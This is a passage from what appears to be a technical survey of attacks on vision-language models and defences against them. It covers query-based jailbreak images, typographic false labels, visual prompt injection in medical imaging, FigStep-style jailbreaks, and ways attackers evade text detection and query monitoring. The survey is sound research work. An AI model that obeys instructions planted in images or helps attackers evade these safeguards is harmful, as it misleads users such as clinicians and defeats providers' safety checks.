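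The gains are still surprising, because 100 directions on a 224-pixel image should get only about 51% of the gradient's signs right. One possible reason is that text answers change abruptly. If one of the 100 nudged images changes the caption, its direction dominates the average, and the attack then works less like gradient descent and more like a random search that keeps the changes that help.

A better transfer attack can sometimes replace the queries. Xie and colleagues reached 0.752 on UniDiffuser by transfer alone, slightly above the 0.743 AttackVLM reached with queries. But on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, their attack raised the score only from 0.443 to 0.458.

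### Optimising from scratch

Guan and colleagues' attack, ZO-SPSA, makes a jailbreak image without a surrogate. It uses the two-point estimate but follows only its sign. Each iteration therefore draws a random pattern of pluses and minuses, evaluates the loss twice to test whether the pattern or its reverse lowers it, and moves every pixel value accordingly.

The query-based attack ran for 50,000 iterations, or 100,000 evaluations, while the white-box attack by Qi and colleagues took 5,000 gradient steps. The paper on the query-based attack elsewhere gives the total as 50,000 forward passes, which would halve the number of evaluations. The table shows the share of outputs that a classifier flagged as toxic. Both attacks had a perturbation budget of 16/255.

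| Model | Unaltered image | White-box PGD | ZO-SPSA | Hours, PGD | Hours, ZO-SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 34.2% | 61.3% | 55.5% | 3 | 22 |
| LLaVA | 9.2% | 30.3% | 61.4% | 6 | 48 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 53.6% | 47.4% | 9 | 55 |

ZO-SPSA avoided the 9 to 32 GB of memory that computing gradients adds on these models, but it took six to eight times as long. In a separate test on 100 harmful requests, with no limit on pixel changes, people judged the attack successful on 83% of requests for InstructBLIP, 73% for LLaVA and 60% for MiniGPT-4.

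The LLaVA result is suspicious because a very noisy estimate shouldn't do twice as well as the exact gradient of the same loss. The transfer results are odd too. LLaVA gave toxic outputs 61.4% of the time with the image made for it, 61.5% with the one made for MiniGPT-4 and 61.6% with the one made for InstructBLIP. Schaeffer and colleagues found that jailbreak images hardly ever transfer, so it is hard to believe that images optimised on other models worked just as well. Perhaps any heavily disturbed image makes LLaVA produce toxic outputs more often, or the test conditions differed. Guan and colleagues compare their images with unaltered ones, and a comparison with random noise of the same size would help to show whether any heavy disturbance has this effect. They also report that the loss fluctuated within a range instead of falling steadily, which is another reason to doubt that the optimisation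 accounts for the whole effect.

*Zer0-Jack* (Chen, Wang and Wei, 2024) estimates the gradient for one patch at a time to reduce the noise. A patch of 32 × 32 pixels has about 2% of the values in a 224 × 224 image, so the noise in each estimate is seven times smaller. But covering all 49 patches takes 49 pairs of queries, and using the same number of queries to average 49 estimates for the whole image reduces the noise just as much. Estimating by patch therefore saves queries only if some patches matter more than others and the attack concentrates on those, or if updating the image after each patch helps.

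Zer0-Jack is also a jailbreaking attack, and Chen and colleagues report success rates of up to 98.2% on MiniGPT-4. Zer0-Jack used 25 GB of memory to attack LLaVA-1.5-13B, compared with 39 GB for a gradient-based attack. Attacking a 70-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4 took 63 GB. The weights alone would need more than that at 8 bits, so the model probably ran at lower precision.

### What a real service returns

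ZO-SPSA and Zer0-Jack both compute their loss from the probability that the model assigns to a text chosen by the attacker. An attacker who runs the model on their own GPU can easily get this probability. Chen and colleagues argue that many commercial services return probabilities too, and they show an example with GPT-4o. But many services return only text, and those that return probabilities usually limit them to the model's own answer and a few likely alternatives. If the target text isn't among these, the attacker can't compute the loss.

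Saving images to files is another obstacle for ZO-SPSA, because files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If the method's pixel values run from 0 to 1, its nudges typically change a value by about 0.03 of a step on that scale. Both nudged images would round to the same file, so the difference between their scores would contain no information about the gradient.

If the model returns only text, the attacker has to turn each answer into a number with a text encoder or a judge model. A judge adds another model call to every query. Small changes to the image also leave the score unchanged. In the traffic light example, an image that lowers the logit of "stop" from 13.1 to 12.9 is progress, but the model still answers "stop", so the score doesn't show it. The attacker has to make larger changes, which give a less accurate estimate of the gradient at the current image.

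*MAA* (2025) mentions that large VLMs also respond differently to the same input at different times. Suppose this makes the similarity score vary by 0.05 from one query to the next, while a small change to the image shifts it by 0.01. The difference between two scores then has a typical error of 0.07, and the attacker would have to repeat the pair 50 times to reduce the error to 0.01, which takes 100 queries for one direction. Always picking the most likely token removes most of this variation, where the service offers that setting.

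Providers can limit and log requests. At a hypothetical limit of 60 requests per minute, AttackVLM's 800 queries would take 13 minutes and ZO-SPSA's 100,000 would take 28 hours. The queries are also conspicuous, since ordinary users rarely upload hundreds of near-copies of one picture. A provider could compute a short fingerprint of each upload that small pixel changes barely affect, and flag accounts whose uploads keep matching. Spreading the queries over several accounts helps only if the provider doesn't compare fingerprints between accounts. Most published results come from open models that the researchers ran themselves, without these obstacles.

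### Attacks that need fewer queries

One way to save queries is to change fewer pixels. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents HardPatch, which uses only the model's text answers. HardPatch divides the image into 49 patches, blanks each in turn and measures how much the answer changes. It then replaces the most influential patch with noise and refines the noise by testing random changes and averaging those that bring the answer closer to the target. If the attack still fails, it moves on to the next patch, using at most four.

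The choice of patches matters, since putting them in random order cut similarity to the target from 0.86 to 0.71 on one BLIP-2 task. Optimising the noise matters too. Blanking patches without adding noise scored 0.46 on BLIP-2, against 0.84 for the full attack. HardPatch scored 0.76 on GPT-4V and 0.77 on Claude 3.5. In most tests the target was "Unknown", which is a fairly natural answer to a damaged picture, although "Bomb" scored almost as well on the open models. The altered patches can be visible.

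Ai and colleagues report that HardPatch needs about 150 queries, half as many as a similar attack on the whole image, but their stated settings would require many more. Ranking the patches takes 49 queries, and a single update of one patch tests 200 random changes, which brings the total to about 250. With 100 updates for each of four patches, the total would be about 80,000. Their run times can't show which count is right, since one comparison gives 2.4 minutes per image and another gives 3 to 10 seconds.

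Better directions can also save queries. *Position* recommends structured directions over random ones, and an attacker with a surrogate encoder could use the surrogate's gradient as a structured direction. If that gradient had a cosine of only 0.05 with the victim's, it would still be about 30 times as well aligned with the victim's gradient as a typical random direction in a 336-pixel image.

### Who does the computation

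Query attacks look cheap because the attacker may need no GPU at all. The victim's provider does the work instead and charges for each query. By the formula used earlier, a forward pass through a 7-billion-parameter model with 640 tokens takes about 9 TFLOPs, which gives these estimates for one image:

| Attack | Passes through the victim | TFLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| PRAF-Attack, three surrogates | None | 57 |
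| Whole-model PGD, 100 steps | 100 forward, 100 backward | 1,800 |
| HardPatch, reported queries | 150 forward | 1,300 |
| HardPatch, stated settings | 80,000 forward | 717,000 |
| AttackVLM, query stage | 800 forward | 7,200 |
| White-box jailbreak, 5,000 steps | 5,000 forward, 5,000 backward | 90,000 |
| ZO-SPSA, 50,000 iterations | 100,000 forward | 900,000 |

The totals in the two jailbreak rows are for one target text per pass. Guan and colleagues used batches of eight, so ZO-SPSA's total would be eight times as large if each batch held eight texts. For a victim with 70 billion parameters, each query takes ten times as much arithmetic, and AttackVLM's 800 queries take about 72,000 TFLOPs.

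The memory savings are less useful than they look. Guan and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both measured them while running the victim model on their own hardware, which requires access to its weights. Anyone with the weights can compute exact gradients and save memory through gradient checkpointing, which adds far less computation than the tenfold increase in iterations that ZO-SPSA needs.

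## Text in images and written prompts, with no optimisation

An attacker can also write text in the image or the prompt without optimising it. This needs no gradients or surrogate model, and sometimes takes only one query.

Attacks that use text in images go back to CLIP. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons* describes units in CLIP that respond to the same concept in any form. One responds to a picture of a spider, the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, so adding dollar signs to a photograph of a dog can make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. OpenAI called these typographic attacks and found that photographs of handwriting often work too, so an attack can require "no more technology than pen and paper".

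*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that the model was learning to read. CLIP probably learned this in training because words in a web picture often appear in its caption too, so reading them helps to match the two.

To classify a picture, CLIP compares the picture's vector with the vectors of the possible labels and picks the label with the highest cosine similarity. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clock next to a note that reads "taxi". The encoder gave "taxi" a probability of 87.6% and "clock" 12.4%. CLIP models typically multiply their cosines by about 100 before converting them to probabilities. At that scale, the cosine for "taxi" was only about 0.02 higher than for "clock" (ln(87.6/12.4)/100).

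VLMs can't ignore text in images, because people use them to read receipts, charts and road signs. Attackers exploit this in three ways. They can add a label that misstates what the picture shows. They can plant an instruction to do something the user didn't ask for, which is called visual prompt injection. In a jailbreak, they move a harmful request from the prompt into the picture, where safety training may fail to block it. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) compares prompt injection to a "power struggle" between the text in the image and the user's prompt, whereas in its own jailbreak the two work together.

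### False labels

Westerhoff and colleagues took 1,162 photographs of everyday objects next to sticky notes with unrelated handwritten words. They also made two copies of each photograph, one with the note blanked out and one with the word typed in digitally. The VLMs had to choose between the object and the word on the note.

| Model | Correct, blank note | Correct, handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
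| CLIP ViT-L/14 (LLaVA's encoder) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The three LLaVA models share an encoder that, on its own, picks the written word about two-thirds of the time. The largest model still names the object correctly in 85% of cases, so information about the object must reach the language model. This is probably because LLaVA uses CLIP's patch vectors instead of its summary vector, and the vectors for patches that show the object still contain information about it.

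A larger language model generally helps, but Llama 3.2 Vision does worse than a LLaVA model less than half its size. The encoder's training data also matters. One CLIP architecture scored between 68% and 92% on the handwritten notes, depending on the dataset it was trained on. But when Westerhoff and colleagues built a VLM with a more resistant encoder, it wasn't clearly more robust, and its general performance fell.

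The attacker doesn't need a physical note. On average, the handwritten words fooled the VLMs on 325 pictures and the typed words on 297.

Choosing the words carefully makes the attack stronger. *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (2024) had the VLM itself write the misleading text, which lowered classification performance by up to 33%. Text from one model also misled others. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (Wang, Zhao and Larson, 2025) considered an attacker with many pictures, who has to vary the words because a gatekeeper could easily spot repeated text. Matching words to pictures by their CLIP similarity raised the success rate by 21% over random choice. This requires forward passes through CLIP but no gradients.

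The sticky-note test offers the false label as one of two answers. A model that describes the picture freely could mention both the clock and the note, so the test may overstate the attack's effect. Even so, GPT-4o lost less than three percentage points of accuracy. PRAF-Attack, which optimises pixels on surrogates, made the same model describe a chosen target in 92.5% of cases. The tests differ, but false labels on familiar objects seem to be a weak attack on strong models.

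### Instructions planted in an image

GPT-4o did much worse when the text was an instruction. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) asked four VLMs to describe 18 medical images with confirmed cancers, including CT scans, ultrasound images and photographs of skin. They also instructed the models to ignore the lesion, with text in the prompt, in the image itself or in an image shown just before it.

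| Model | Lesions missed, no attack | Lesions missed, with instruction | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The success rate here is roughly the increase in missed lesions, so it leaves out lesions the model would have missed anyway. Most jailbreak studies don't make this correction.

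One possible reason for GPT-4o's different results is that developers train models to follow instructions, and GPT-4o may not distinguish the user's from someone else's. It may also rely more on text when an image is hard to recognise. A clock is easy to recognise, but GPT-4o missed more than a fifth of the lesions even without an attack. Difficulty recognising images can't be the whole explanation, though, because the models had trouble recognising organs in both endoscopy images and tissue slides, yet the attack succeeded 32% of the time on endoscopy and 61% on slides.

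Clusmann and colleagues also tried text in low contrast or tiny letters, which a doctor could easily overlook. Such text worked about as well as large, clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. On Claude 3 Opus, low contrast cut the share of lesions the model missed from 69% to 14%, perhaps because it could no longer read the instruction. Instructions in the preceding image were less effective overall.

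Asking the models to behave ethically reduced the attack success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but didn't help the other three models. Having a second copy of each model check the first answer for manipulation didn't reliably stop the attack on any of the four.

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (2026), Zhang, Qadir and colleagues tested newer models on 100 video clips. The tasks included finding polyps, bleeding and forgotten gauze. The table shows the models' accuracy.

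| Model | No attack | Text in the prompt | Text on screen throughout | Text on screen briefly at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% | 61% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% | 39% |

Text shown on screen throughout the clip did about as much damage as text in the prompt, so an attacker who can alter only the video feed is about as dangerous as one who can alter the prompt.

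In the bleeding test, the overlay falsely stated that the system had detected no bleeding. Zhang and colleagues call this prompt injection, but it is closer to a false label. The difference matters for defence, because a model that ignores instructions in images may still be misled by a false statement in one. The attack also worked in reverse, with Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy falling from 70% to 3% when the overlay claimed bleeding in clips that had none.

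An overlay styled as a device readout was as effective as the plain overlay on o4-mini-high, but less effective on the other three models. Each of these tests used only ten clips, so small differences could be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to assess the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict. Under attack, these intermediate assessments got worse too, especially those of flow and quantity. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the text disrupts perception rather than just overriding the final answer. But the models may instead have taken the conclusion from the overlay and written observations to fit it, and we can't tell which happened from the answers alone.

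Agents that operate software from screenshots are exposed in the same way because they have to read the screen. NVIDIA's hypothetical attacker, who controls an advertisement on a web page, could write an instruction there instead of computing a patch. The medical success rates are a poor guide to how often this would work, because a misleading description requires only one wrong answer, while an agent may need to take several steps to do harm and may have to ask its user for permission during them.

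### Harmful requests moved into the picture

In *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) wrote 1,680 questions on 13 topics that a model should refuse or treat with caution. For each question, they moved the key phrase from the prompt into an image, which showed the phrase as text, a generated picture of what it describes, or both. They tested 12 open models and gave the most detailed results for LLaVA-1.5.

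The average success rate on the 7-billion-parameter version rose from 41.0% with text alone to 71.5% with the phrase written in the image. This average combines two very different groups of topics.

| Topics | Text only | Generated picture | Written phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight harmful topics, such as fraud and malware | 11.4% | 16.1% | 55.2% |
| Five political and professional topics | 88.4% | 92.2% | 97.6% |
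| All 13 | 41.0% | 45.4% | 71.5% |

In the second group, an answer could count as a success for giving financial advice without a disclaimer, for example. The model did this nearly every time even without an attack. The effect on the harmful topics is therefore much larger than the overall average. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, rates the severity of harm separately, along with how well the image and the text each conceal the intent.

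FigStep, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025, puts the harmful content into an image and adds a harmless text prompt. Gong and colleagues tested it on 500 requests and six open models, with five attempts per request. It succeeded on 82.5% of requests on average, compared with 44.8% when the questions were asked in plain text.

Part of that gain is unrelated to safety training. CogVLM answered only 8.2% of the plain questions, mostly because it handles prompts without images badly, but 87.0% with FigStep. Excluding CogVLM, FigStep raised the average from 52.1% to 81.6%. The clearest evidence that FigStep gets around safety training comes from the version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama 2, a language model with thorough safety training. FigStep raised success on that version from 23.8% to 82.6%.

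Gong and colleagues also tested parts of the attack separately on 50 requests. On the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, the full attack succeeded on 92% of them. The same words succeeded on 60% when all were sent as text, and a picture of the original question succeeded on none. Success therefore depends on both how the request is phrased and whether the harmful words are in the image.

The researchers compared the models' internal vectors for harmful and harmless requests to find out why the models didn't recognise the harmful ones. For LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, the two groups were clearly separate when the requests came as text but overlapped when they came as images. This fits the idea that safety training on text doesn't carry over to images, but that idea doesn't explain the results for CogVLM, where the groups overlapped in both formats.

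FigStep's success rate also depends on the number of attempts. With one attempt per request, it succeeded on 82% of the 50 requests with LLaVA and about 60% with MiniGPT-4. If every request had a 60% chance on each independent attempt, five attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The measured rate for MiniGPT-4 after five attempts was 90%, so the model refused some requests much more consistently than others.

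### Written prompts against optimised images

Gong and colleagues compared FigStep with other attacks on the Llama 2 version of MiniGPT-4. They used 150 requests, 50 on each of three topics, that had never succeeded as plain questions, so the baseline success rate is zero. The table gives averages over the three topics.

| Attack | What the attacker makes | Success |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Text optimised with gradients | 7% |
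| Three written methods | Text | 0–3% |
| DeepInception | Text that wraps the request in fiction | 43% |
| Qi and colleagues' attack | One optimised image for all requests | 15% |
| Jailbreak in Pieces | Image optimised on the vision encoder | 27% |
| MM-SafetyBench's method | Key phrase in an image | 33% |
| FigStep | Text in an image | 69% |
| FigStep with ten more prompts | Text in an image, prompts reworded by GPT-4 | 91% |

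The best text-only prompt beat both kinds of optimised image and the text optimiser GCG, although most of the written prompts failed almost completely. Carlini and colleagues found that image attacks beat text attacks, but their text attacks were automatic optimisers like GCG. GCG also did worse than the optimised images here, so the two studies agree.

The ranking has weaknesses. It comes from FigStep's developers and covers one old model. Each written prompt got five attempts, and Qi and colleagues made their image to elicit harmful text in general rather than answers to these requests.

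Optimising the pixels can help hide the text. Gong and colleagues started from random noise and optimised it until the encoder gave it vectors similar to those of the FigStep image. The resulting image succeeded on 66% of requests, almost as often as the readable version. But this method requires access to the encoder's weights, and an image that starts as noise may still look suspicious.

#### Prompts written by another model

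Using a second language model to reword the text prompt can raise the success rate, as the last row of the table shows. When GPT-4 reworded FigStep's prompt in ten ways, the success rate rose from 69% to 91%. The same method raised the rate from 25% to 61% for a simpler version of Jailbreak in Pieces that used readable text and no optimisation.

If each rewording gets five attempts, the total is 50 queries per request. GCG used 128,000 queries, and ZO-SPSA needs about 100,000 for one image. GPT-4 wrote the rewordings without seeing the victim model's answers, so the gain came from trying more phrasings, not from feedback.

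### What the words cost and what gives them away

By the earlier estimate, a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 9 TFLOPs to process an image and a short prompt. Five FigStep attempts therefore take about 45 TFLOPs and 50 attempts about 450, plus the compute for generating answers. The white-box jailbreak with 5,000 gradient steps takes about 90,000 TFLOPs, though the resulting image can be reused for many requests. Checking the results can take more effort than the attack. Gong and colleagues, for example, reviewed 66,000 answers by hand.

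The main drawback of written text is that people can see it. Westerhoff and colleagues found that larger notes mislead encoders more, so making an attack stronger often makes it more obvious. Visibility hardly matters in a jailbreak, because the attacker is the user and nobody else needs to see the image.

Software can also read the text in these images. Gong and colleagues report that GPT-4V and GPT-4o already used text detection, and that FigStep had to be modified to attack them. Developers can also train a model to refuse a known pattern, and both FigStep and MM-SafetyBench have been public since 2023. Their success rates on models from that year are therefore weak evidence of how well they would work on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

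Liu and colleagues found that some of their 12 models gave harmless answers only because they misread the text or didn't understand the task, so a low attack success rate doesn't always mean that a model is safe. A successor that reads better could be easier to jailbreak unless its safety training improves too. Liu and colleagues also put a short safety instruction before each request, which cut the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 77% to 16% in a smaller version of the benchmark. The instruction helped less on other models, probably because they are worse at following instructions.

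## Defences, and how they change the comparison

Defences act at different points between the image and the answer, so most hinder some attacks but not others. Ye and colleagues divide them into changes to the model's training and measures applied when the model answers, such as cleaning the input or checking the output.

### Adversarially trained encoders

The best-studied defence retrains the vision encoder on altered images, using the min-max scheme of Mądry and colleagues. TeCoA, introduced by Mao and colleagues in 2023, does this with CLIP and labelled ImageNet images. PGD alters each image to make CLIP pick the wrong label, and training then adjusts the encoder so that CLIP picks the right one.

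Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two problems with using such an encoder in a VLM. Training on ImageNet's labels can distort the vectors of everything else. TeCoA's loss also depends only on the direction of a vector, whereas a VLM uses its length too. Their own method, FARE, needs no labels. If E is the original encoder and E′ the one in training, it minimises

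max ‖E′(z) − E(x)‖² over all z with |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

PGD finds the altered picture whose vector is furthest from the original encoder's vector for the clean picture. Training then moves the altered picture's vector closer to that original vector. Clean pictures keep roughly their old vectors, so a developer can swap the new encoder into a finished VLM without retraining anything else.

Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that training FARE takes about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. They went through ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures twice, with ten PGD steps and one training step per picture. That makes 28 million steps, compared with 12.8 billion for CLIP's original training. At 0.7 TFLOPs per step, FARE's training, which the developer does once, takes roughly 20 million TFLOPs, as much as 11,000 whole-model attacks of 100 steps on a 7-billion-parameter VLM.

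The table shows scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B under a series of whole-model APGD attacks. The number after each encoder's name is the budget used in its training, in units of 1/255.

| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA-2 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9% | 33.8% | 21.8% |
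| FARE-2 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% |
| TeCoA-4 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 41.0% | 31.7% |
| FARE-4 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% |

FARE-4 lowers the clean caption score by 11%. Under attack at 4/255, the model's score is 40% of that reduced clean score, while the original model's score falls to almost nothing. That is a big improvement, but an attacker can still ruin many captions with changes that are hard to see.

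The loss of accuracy on clean images also varies by dataset. When Schlarmann and colleagues used the encoders directly as classifiers, FARE-4 lowered accuracy on ImageNet only from 74.9% to 70.4%, but on satellite photographs it lowered accuracy from 62.6% to 18.3%. LLaVA's score on a test for imagined objects also fell, from 84.5 to 76.3. A developer whose users send unusual pictures may lose much more accuracy with this defence than the caption scores suggest.

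#### Chosen texts and jailbreaks

Robust encoders do better against attackers who want the model to output a specific text. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce six chosen texts, each on 25 images, with 10,000 APGD steps per image. The attack succeeded every time with the original CLIP encoder, even at a perturbation limit of 2/255, but never with TeCoA-4 or FARE-4 at either 2/255 or 4/255.

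The description of models with a FARE encoder as "completely robust" holds only for the perturbation budgets tested. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, targeted attacks on a FARE encoder mostly succeeded at a budget of 8/255. A gradient step against this encoder takes no more compute but achieves less, and the attacker's easiest remedy is to make a larger, more visible change to the image.

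Schlarmann and colleagues also ran the jailbreak by Qi and colleagues against LLaVA with each encoder and counted harmful answers to 40 requests.

| Encoder | Unaltered image | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 12 | 24 | 28 | 36 |
| TeCoA-4 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 23 |
| FARE-4 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 23 |

With the robust encoders, attacks at budgets up to 32/255 got the model to answer almost no additional requests, although 32/255 is eight times the budget used to train those encoders. The model still answered about a third of the requests without any attack, which no encoder can fix. Schlarmann and colleagues call the test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness, because researchers are still developing jailbreak attacks and may find stronger ones.

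#### Transfer and typographic attacks

Images made for the original CLIP mostly stop working. Schlarmann and colleagues optimised images on all of OpenFlamingo at 4/255 and showed them to LLaVA, which has a different language model but the same encoder. The caption score fell to 25.5 with the original CLIP and stayed at 108.8 with FARE-4. (The first figure also shows that whole-model images can transfer well when the aim is just to spoil a caption and the encoder is shared, quite unlike jailbreak images.)

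Replacing CLIP with a robust encoder such as TeCoA or FARE protects mainly against attackers who don't know about the swap. Both encoders are public, so an attacker can optimise on them instead, and the images that Mei and colleagues made on TeCoA also worked on FARE and the original CLIP. The tests give little evidence about attacks such as PRAF-Attack, which use several surrogates and a perturbation budget of 16/255.

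There is no reason to expect the robust encoders to give much protection against typographic attacks. A sticky note changes some pixel values by 100 or more, far outside the range the encoders trained on. FARE is also designed to preserve the original vectors of ordinary photographs, which include a photograph of a clock beside a note reading "taxi". The robust encoders seem to read less well, which might weaken some typographic attacks but also makes the model worse at reading receipts and road signs. LLaVA's accuracy on TextVQA, which asks about writing in pictures, fell from 37.1% to 27.6% with FARE-4 and 20.7% with TeCoA-4.

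### Building the VLM around a robust encoder

Keeping the new encoder close to CLIP makes it easy to install but limits how robust it can become. More recent work drops this requirement and retrains the connector and language model on top of a more robust encoder. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) reports significant benefits when the encoder is adversarially trained at large scale on images and text together before being added to the VLM.

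*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, from June 2026, offers a cheap way to choose the encoder. It fits a single matrix W that maps the robust encoder's vectors onto CLIP's, by minimising

1 − cos(E_CLIP(x), W · E_robust(x))

averaged over many pictures. The mapped encoder can then classify pictures from text labels as CLIP does, and a short PGD attack at 1/255 shows how much of that ability survives. Encoders with large-scale adversarial training on captioned pictures did well. Those trained only on ImageNet's labels did much worse, so robustness as a classifier is a poor guide to robustness in a VLM.

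Under strong attacks, VLMs built on the better encoders scored 28 points higher on captions and 11.7% higher in accuracy on questions than VLMs with encoders like FARE. Adversarial training of the VLM itself added another 1.9 points on captions and 4.3% on questions. The same training made an ordinary CLIP-based LLaVA worse, both on clean images and under attack, probably because this stage adjusts the connector and the language model, which can't recover information that a fragile encoder has already corrupted.

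This last stage takes a lot of computation because every training example needs its own attack on the whole model. An ordinary training step takes about 6PN operations, for P parameters and N tokens, and each PGD step adds 4PN. With k PGD steps per example, training takes 1 + 2k/3 times as much computation as ordinary training, or 7.7 times as much for ten steps. For gains of that size, most developers would do better to use the extra computation on the encoder.

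### Processing the image first

A developer who can't retrain the model can process each picture before it reaches the model. JPEG compression removes fine detail that people hardly notice. DiffPure, a form of diffusion purification, adds random noise to the picture, then uses an image-generating network to remove the noise, ideally along with the perturbation.

Wang and colleagues tested both defences against transfer attacks with a pixel budget of 16/255. The exception is AdvDiffVLM, which makes its altered images with a diffusion model and doesn't keep to a pixel budget. The table gives the attacks' average success rates on four open models.

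| Attack | No defence | JPEG | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiffVLM | 25.5% | 20.8% | 14.5% |
| M-Attack | 60.7% | 40.8% | 13.8% |
| FOA-Attack | 64.5% | 44.7% | 16.9% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 77.6% | 58.2% | 34.5% |
| MPCAttack | 81.8% | 67.8% | 37.9% |
| PRAF-Attack | 88.6% | 70.1% | 42.7% |

JPEG compression takes almost no compute but leaves most attacks largely effective. DiffPure more than halves the success rate of every attack except AdvDiffVLM, but it runs a large network many times on each uploaded image, and nearly all uploads are harmless.

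Wang and colleagues attribute PRAF-Attack's resilience to its coarse-to-fine targets and its use of intermediate layers, which they think produce large structures instead of fragile detail. Their results only weakly support this. PRAF-Attack kept 79% of its success after JPEG compression and 48% after DiffPure, while MPCAttack, which has neither feature, kept 83% and 46%. Both attacks use the same five encoders, which may matter more than those two features. A stronger attack can also lose more similarity before it falls below the threshold for success.

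The protection also depends on the model. JPEG compression reduced PRAF-Attack's success from 86.0% to 58.5% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but only from 88.6% to 81.2% on LLaVA-1.6, whose encoder is closely related to the surrogates. An attack counted as failed if it didn't produce the target description, so the model may still have missed what was really in the photograph.

For whole-model attacks, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* tested strong random transformations of the image as a defence. The transformations raised an ordinary VLM's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of VLMs with robust encoders, with little loss on clean images. This defence needs no training, but the attacker in the test didn't know about the transformations, despite having the model's weights.

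#### When the attacker knows the processing

An attacker who does know can optimise through the processing step, as with resizing. JPEG involves rounding, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, but the compressed picture t(x) looks much like x. The attacker can therefore run the real compression in the forward pass and ignore it in the backward pass:

∇ₓL(f(t(x))) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z)), evaluated at z = t(x)

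Against random transformations, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws at each step, the same expectation over transformation method described earlier for patches. With 30 draws per step, a 100-step attack on a 7-billion-parameter VLM takes 54,000 TFLOPs instead of 1,800, which is still only about three minutes at an A100's maximum speed.

Diffusion purification is harder to optimise through because the gradient has to pass back through many runs of a second large network. That multiplies both time and memory, so this defence probably increases the compute needed for a whole-model attack the most. Transfer attackers can copy these defences by putting the same processing in front of their surrogates. M-Attack already does something similar with random crops, although it uses them to improve transfer.

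The figures for DiffPure and for random transformations both come from attacks that were not adapted in this way. They measure how well processing works against images made without accounting for it. That may be true of most images on the web, but not of images made by a determined attacker.

### Detecting text, repeated queries and bad answers

Text detection is a defence against the attacks that need the least compute. A provider can run text recognition on each picture and either treat any text it finds as untrusted or put that text through the same safety filter as the user's prompt. The filter suits FigStep, which puts the harmful request in the picture, but it doesn't help against a false label such as "taxi", because the word is harmless.

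Blocking every picture with suspicious text would cause too many false alarms. Suppose, using invented figures, that one upload in 10,000 contains a planted instruction, and that a detector catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag about 100 harmless pictures for each real attack.

The measured effects of defences are modest. Gong and colleagues got past text detection in OpenAI's models with a modified FigStep. They also hid the text in optimised noise, which takes gradients through the vision encoder. Text detection can therefore at least push an attacker from a free method to one that needs a GPU and the right weights. In the medical tests by Clusmann and colleagues, asking a second copy of the model to look for manipulation didn't reliably help.

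Detecting repeated queries affects only attacks that learn from the victim model's answers. AttackVLM sends about 100 near-copies of an image for each step, so if a provider blocked an account after 50 similar uploads, the attack couldn't finish its first step. A transfer attack uploads only one finished image, so this defence may mainly push attackers back to using surrogate models.

An output filter that detects harmful answers can stop a jailbreak whether the attacker used gradients, queries or a written prompt. It can't catch an attack that makes the model describe a motorboat as "sheep in a field", because the description is false but contains nothing harmful.

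### More reasoning

Many current models can reason at length before they answer. OpenAI reported in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025) that attacks on two of its early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, generally succeeded less often when the models reasoned for longer. In many tests the success rate approached zero, though there were important exceptions.

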